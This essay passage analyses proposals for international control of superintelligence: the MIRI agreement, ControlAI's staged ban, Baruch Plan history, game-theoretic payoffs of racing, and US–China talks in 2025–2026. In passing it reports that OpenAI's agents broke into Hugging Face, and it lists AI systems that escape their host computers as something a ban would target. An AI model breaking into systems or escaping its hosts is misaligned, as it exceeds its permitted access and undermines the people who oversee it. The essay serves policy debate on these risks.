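Civil libertarians would have reason to object even if every voting rule worked as intended. The body would need to know who owns powerful computers, what those computers run and what AI researchers are working on. A government could use the same information to find its critics or to favour companies loyal to it, and it could call any inconvenient project a danger to humanity. Domestic police would do much of the work, including in countries without independent courts.

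The usual reply is that monitoring chips intrudes much less than monitoring people. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre without reading anyone's messages, and few private individuals own enough chips to appear on the MIRI agreement's register. By comparison, Bostrom's most intrusive version of preventive policing would put a camera and microphone on everyone. If dangerous AI needs thousands of chips, a state can control it without that kind of surveillance.

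This reply is strong for chip registration, but that is only part of what the inspectors would do. To approve a monitored training run, they must have access to all the training data, which may include medical and banking records. The agreement forbids inspectors to remove the data and requires a log of who looks at it. Checking how people use a finished model would be more intrusive, since the inspectors might have to read users' questions or have software read them.

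The restrictions on research apply to people directly. The agreement's suggested checks include interviews by American and Chinese officials, auditors from the two countries inside some organizations, and monitoring of where researchers work. The leading AI companies employ only a few thousand of these researchers, but the drafters estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If important discoveries began to come from outside those companies, officials would be tempted to watch the larger groups too.

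The drafters admit that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They propose to limit the risk of abuse through multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own residents. This shows that such monitoring is possible but gives little reason to think it would not be abused.

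The comparison with an unrestrained race is persuasive if superintelligence is close and a company could keep control of it. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because people would live under the monitoring all that time to prevent a danger that might have been handled another way.

The drafters restrict research partly so that nobody ever has to monitor home computers. Keeping everyone else's computers private would therefore depend on closely supervising AI researchers.

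## Which body would come first and what states would accept

Governments could create the two bodies in four ways. They could ban dangerous AI first and build AGI together later, cooperate first and add enforcement later, set up both bodies in a single treaty, or begin with a few countries and let the rest join. The order affects what each government can still bargain with. Once a country enjoys the benefits of a joint project, it has less reason to admit inspectors. If it has already closed its own AGI projects, it has less to offer in return for a share in a joint one.

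| Order | First step | What would start the next stage | If that never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement first | Governments ban superintelligence and look for secret projects | Scientists show that people can control more powerful AI | The ban goes on indefinitely or breaks down |
| Cooperation first | Governments share research, rules or benefits | A crisis, or a country caught cheating, persuades members to add powers | Countries outside carry on as before |
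| Both at once | One treaty sets up a joint project and bans its competitors | Every essential state accepts the whole treaty | Neither body exists |
| A coalition that widens | A few powerful states bind themselves | Members control enough chips and trade to make staying out expensive | Rival blocs race each other |

### A ban first and joint development later

ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti founded, published a detailed plan for starting with a ban in October 2024. The plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases:

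1. In the first phase, Safety, countries immediately pass laws that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the computers they run on, and they limit how generally capable a system may be.
2. In the second phase, Stability, countries create international institutions so that the controls survive rivalry between governments and attempts at secret development. These include a safety commission, a tribunal and a joint research laboratory.
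3. In the third phase, Flourishing, researchers develop a science of intelligence that lets them build very powerful AI and keep it under human control.

National authorities would therefore enforce the ban before any international body existed. They would not have to wait for a treaty, but the second phase would have to follow quickly. The MIRI agreement estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Companies in a country that had banned superintelligence would soon complain to their government that the law helped only their competitors.

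Twenty years is also a long time to maintain a technical limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 every year, it would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion over 20 years. Something that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ at the end, which one H100 could do in less than a second. The trend would surely slow down well before then. Even so, a ban of this length cannot rely on counting chips and would need limits on research like those in the MIRI agreement.

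The MIRI agreement has no fixed term. Its drafters leave the details open but suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once they had:

- a strong field of research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus about which methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
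- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

Governments could add their own conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. The last item on the list means the halt would end in a cooperative organization, but the drafters do not design one.

The scientific conditions are difficult to test. Researchers could try their methods on the models that the agreement permits, but a method that works on those may fail on a superintelligence, and the halt would prevent anyone from building the models in between. *Against racing to AGI* contains a partial answer. If development runs at half speed, researchers have twice as long to study the models at each level of capability. This is a good argument for slow development, but a weaker one for a complete halt, which would leave researchers with no more capable models to study. An agreement that raised its limits in small steps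 might therefore produce the evidence sooner.

It is unclear who would decide that the conditions had been met. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to end it. The drafters are prepared for a halt lasting decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but do not want to rely on that being enough.

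If the conditions never arrived, the halt would continue for as long as governments could sustain it. The drafters foresee that leaders might one day compare the risk of a secret project succeeding with the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A small yearly chance of collapse adds up. If the halt had a 3 percent chance of failing each year (an invented figure), its chance of lasting 20 years would be:

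0.97²⁰ = 0.54, or 54 percent

A halt that fails after 15 years may still have been worthwhile if researchers used the time well. But it could end in a worse race than the one it stopped, with cheaper training methods and more countries able to take part.

### Building something together first

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy argue that it is "perhaps easier to bring people together to do something" than to create a group that tells everyone else what not to do. On this view, governments should begin with the joint AGI project.

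The article itself makes this advice hard to follow. It describes our world as "not yet ready" for the coordination a joint project needs and offers the watchdog as a fallback, but it also describes the watchdog as even less likely to be created. Both bodies rest on the same treaty, so a government that blocked the treaty would block both.

In their claim about building and forbidding, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy seem to be wrong about bans in general but right about a watchdog with its own powers. Fifteen countries joined the agreement to build the space station, and CERN has 25 member states, while more than 190 countries have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and about as many belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments can evidently agree on prohibitions, though most of them gave up little because they had no plans to make those weapons. Neither treaty created an agency that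 can shut down a programme in a country that refuses.

The IAEA began with cooperation and gained broader inspection powers later. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Its inspectors gained access to all the declared nuclear material of most countries only through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. They gained wider rights to look for undeclared work in 1997, after they had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

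Sharing nuclear technology also spread the means to make nuclear weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. An organization that gave its members powerful AI models before it could inspect those members might repeat this mistake much faster.

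Still, the IAEA eventually acquired inspectors, and it might never have existed if its founders had insisted on them from the start. But a scandal or a disaster usually prompts the move to stronger powers, and although the nuclear scandals left time to improve the rules, an uncontrolled superintelligence might not. If no scandal came, the organization could publish standards for years while a country outside it completed an AGI.

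### The Baruch Plan and the attempt to do both at once

MAGIC would open a joint laboratory and ban its competitors at the same time. In 1946 the United States offered the Soviet Union something similar for atomic energy.

The idea came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police competing national programmes. If an international authority owned the uranium mines and ran the dangerous plants itself, any national plant of that kind would be illegal, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also do research and share the benefits, so it would combine the policing and cooperative bodies.

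Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan, added penalties. He told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that punishment for violators must be certain and that no country could use its veto to escape it. The United States would wait until the control system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months after it took effect. Each state would punish violations under its own law. International control would come afterwards, and the veto would stay.

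Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveys and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs, about nine in total, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations.

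The dispute over the veto made matters worse, because the United States and its friends had a comfortable majority in the UN and, without a veto, could have voted to punish the Soviet Union. Acheson thought Baruch's punishment clause added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet government reject it. Whatever the voting rules were, if a great power seriously broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war over it.

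On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet consent and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better sequence probably wouldn't have saved the plan, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one. But the argument over sequence would return in any negotiation over AGI. The country in the lead would want inspections before it gave up its advantage, and the country behind would want the leader to stop first. The MIRI agreement handles this better than Baruch did, since both countries would stop large training runs together and both would have a veto. This is possible partly because everyone keeps their existing models, so neither side has to destroy anything before it trusts the other, although the side with better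 models keeps some of its lead.

The veto is a harder problem. Baruch's proposal to remove it lost Soviet support. MIRI's draft keeps the veto, which may make it impossible to punish either of the two countries that matter most.

### A few countries first

A small coalition can begin before every country agrees. The MIRI agreement starts with the United States and China, and its drafters expect nearly every other country to follow because of the two countries' influence and lead in AI. Members would receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and holdouts might face sanctions. The agreement would also expand in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures. Governments would add the more demanding parts as political support grew.

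Miotti now favours a different coalition. His September 2026 article calls for strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and make sure that nobody else builds it, and says explicitly that this does not mean a global regulator. His June 2026 essay in the online magazine *Persuasion* makes a similar case, with the coalition using export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders. (People have also credited this essay to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, but his name appears only in a notice for an online event above the text.) ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* follows the same order, with individual countries legislating first and then building pressure for a treaty.

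The two coalitions treat China differently. The MIRI drafters would make it a founder with a veto. Miotti would seek agreements with other countries one by one, backed by the West's leverage over chips. China could join, but the coalition would have to deter it if it refused. A Western coalition would probably be easier to form, but it would leave out the country most able to catch up with the United States, and it might convince China that the real purpose was to keep it behind. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would instead have European governments pressure Washington.

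Nuclear exporters provide an encouraging precedent. After India's test in 1974, seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common rules for their sales. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The Cold War rivals took part because neither wanted more nuclear powers. But in 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, largely at the request of the United States, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A large country that stays outside an AI coalition may likewise expect to get what it wants eventually without accepting the rules.

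A coalition is ready to widen when a country outside it would lose more by staying out than by joining. Most countries could reach this point early because so few suppliers make advanced chips. If one major country never reached it, that country might gather its own suppliers and allies, which would create a second organization, and each would call the other's projects unauthorized.

### When two rivals would both hold back

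All these orders require the leading states to prefer an agreement to a race. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, begins with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If inspectors detect a race with probability *d* and a country caught racing suffers a penalty *P*, the average penalty for racing is *d* × *P*. The table applies two invented penalties to the original payoffs, assuming a 50 percent chance of detection.

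| What country A does | A's payoff if B holds back | A's payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, with no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Races, with a penalty of 3 if caught | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Races, with a penalty of 5 if caught | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With no penalty, A should race whether B races or holds back. With a penalty of 3, A should hold back if it expects B to hold back, and race if it expects B to race. With a penalty of 5, A should hold back whatever B does. In general, an average penalty above 1 per violation lets two countries that trust each other stay within the agreement, and an average above 2 removes the need for trust. Better inspection can replace harsher punishment. If inspectors caught 90 percent of violations, a penalty of 3 would average 2.7 per violation, which would also remove the need for trust.

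The last column rests on a large unstated assumption that somebody punishes A even though B is racing too. B cannot credibly do so, so a third party would have to punish both. The need for such a third party is the best theoretical argument for a World Police, but in practice, if A and B are the United States and China, no third party is strong enough. Two superpowers can more realistically hope for the lower threshold, at which each cooperates as long as it believes the other will.

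Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take another route and argue that the payoffs themselves are wrong. They change them in three steps:

1. They reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for everyone.
2. They reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others.
3. They raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because cooperation makes AI safer and may reduce the risk of war.

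The result is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each hunter does best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should settle for a hare. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. With the final payoffs, holding back is the better choice when:

5*q* > 3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/3

A government would then need only moderate confidence in its rival. According to the paper, the numbers show only the order of the outcomes, so one-third is an illustration.

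The third step matters more to the argument than they admit. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the first two steps. But at that point, a country that races gets the same payoff as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 in each case), and a higher payoff if its rival races (1 against 0), so racing is never worse and is sometimes better. Only the extra benefits of cooperation make it rational to hold back, and a government would receive those benefits only after an agreement was working. This favours designs that provide some benefits early, such as joint safety research or warnings about accidents.

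Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unrealistic to treat a rival as certain to race, because each country's conduct influences the other's. They do not claim that a country should hold back if its rival were certain to race. They also argue that no real race was under way in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between countries. A country that starts racing because it thinks a race is inevitable may therefore cause one.

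### The case for racing, and for waiting

Supporters of racing have serious reasons. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world was at stake. That year a US congressional commission on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out three further arguments for racing. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying it would also harm people. Safety researchers may need the most advanced models to study and to use as assistants. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, even a short lead could become permanent.

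They reply that a lead would be difficult to keep, because rivals can steal a model's files, train their own models on its answers, or sabotage the project. They add that safety research alone would not prevent a preventive war or the misuse of an obedient AGI. I find the first point persuasive for a lead of a few months, but weaker if the leading country's AI also becomes much better at protecting its secrets.

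The Trump administration's objection is partly about who makes the rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI, and argued that progress depended on the independence of nations. Trump has also maintained that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). These are strong reasons to refuse a rule that binds only American companies, but weaker reasons to refuse an agreement that would bind China equally, if the United States could verify China's compliance. Still, the MIRI drafters concede that their agreement would give up the American technological lead, which any administration would find hard to defend.

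Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects for other reasons. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He compares rules for superintelligence to safety rules for jet airliners written before anyone had invented the jet engine. He also thinks machines will not want to dominate people unless someone builds that in. He would regulate products but not research, because he thinks restricting research would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

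If LeCun is right about language models, governments have more time than the MIRI drafters fear, and a ban could do harm for years without preventing anything. But he expects other methods to succeed eventually and works on them himself, and a limit on compute might not cover those methods. His argument is therefore stronger against acting now than against preparing to act.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

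In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed. According to Miotti, they included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The signatures show that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but the statement does not specify who would enforce the ban.

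Legislators took it up the next year. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to promote an international agreement. That month more than 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation for a national ban and work towards an international one. Miotti's organization campaigns for such laws, so his account is hopeful. In Britain, a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without the government's help, and the American bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. Both bills put a national ban first, as *A Narrow Path* does.

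The White House preferred voluntary measures but was willing to use force of law when it saw a threat to national security. In his Persuasion essay, Miotti describes how the administration set up voluntary reviews of new models after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. When Anthropic released a weaker version, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using it, and the company had to disable both models. The government could evidently stop a domestic company quickly without an international body.

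On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not cover foreign developers or forbid any training run, so it creates neither kind of body.

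The United Nations held its own debate a week earlier, which Aguirre (2026) summarizes in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of accidents.

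All this came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If governments need a crisis to persuade them to add enforcement, this one was not big enough, since it produced only a declaration and several speeches. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, stop AI from improving itself and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. He did not ask for a new international body, but if enough large markets adopted these rules, they would amount to a coalition even without a treaty.

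China has been more favourable to a cooperative organization. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, which would coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI. The United States was unlikely to want to join a body based in China, but the proposal suggests that China would accept common rules and shared benefits more readily than foreign inspectors.

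### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China made most of their progress directly with each other. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). A few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

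On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the leaders' next meeting to advance it. In September, Trump had still been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

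Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the next day Bessent announced an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's words and a more general account of Xi's remarks from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The new agreement extends one that Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear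 weapons.

The leaders therefore did discuss AI in November, but these reports describe a conversation between presidents and do not mention a separate session where experts compared their testing methods. It remains uncertain whether the dialogue itself met as promised.

Trump went further on 20 November and told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said he had worried that superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Still, this was a change from two months before, when he had rejected international governance at the UN. It suggests that he objects to limits mainly when an organization he does not control sets them.

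Chips remained in dispute. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought both sides might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. Trump said afterwards he wanted to sell China only older chips, though he recognized China would then make its own. He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he kept to that, it would be difficult to follow MAGIC's suggestion of putting a joint AGI project in a neutral country such as Singapore.

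By late November the two governments had accepted an alert channel, talks about testing and a principle for military use. These are early forms of cooperation, much like the confidence-building measures the MIRI drafters would begin with. Neither government had agreed to limit training or to allow foreign inspectors into its data centres. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, about three weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. The guardrails would compete for attention with tariffs and chip sales, and either leader might be tempted to make concessions on one in return for gains on the other.
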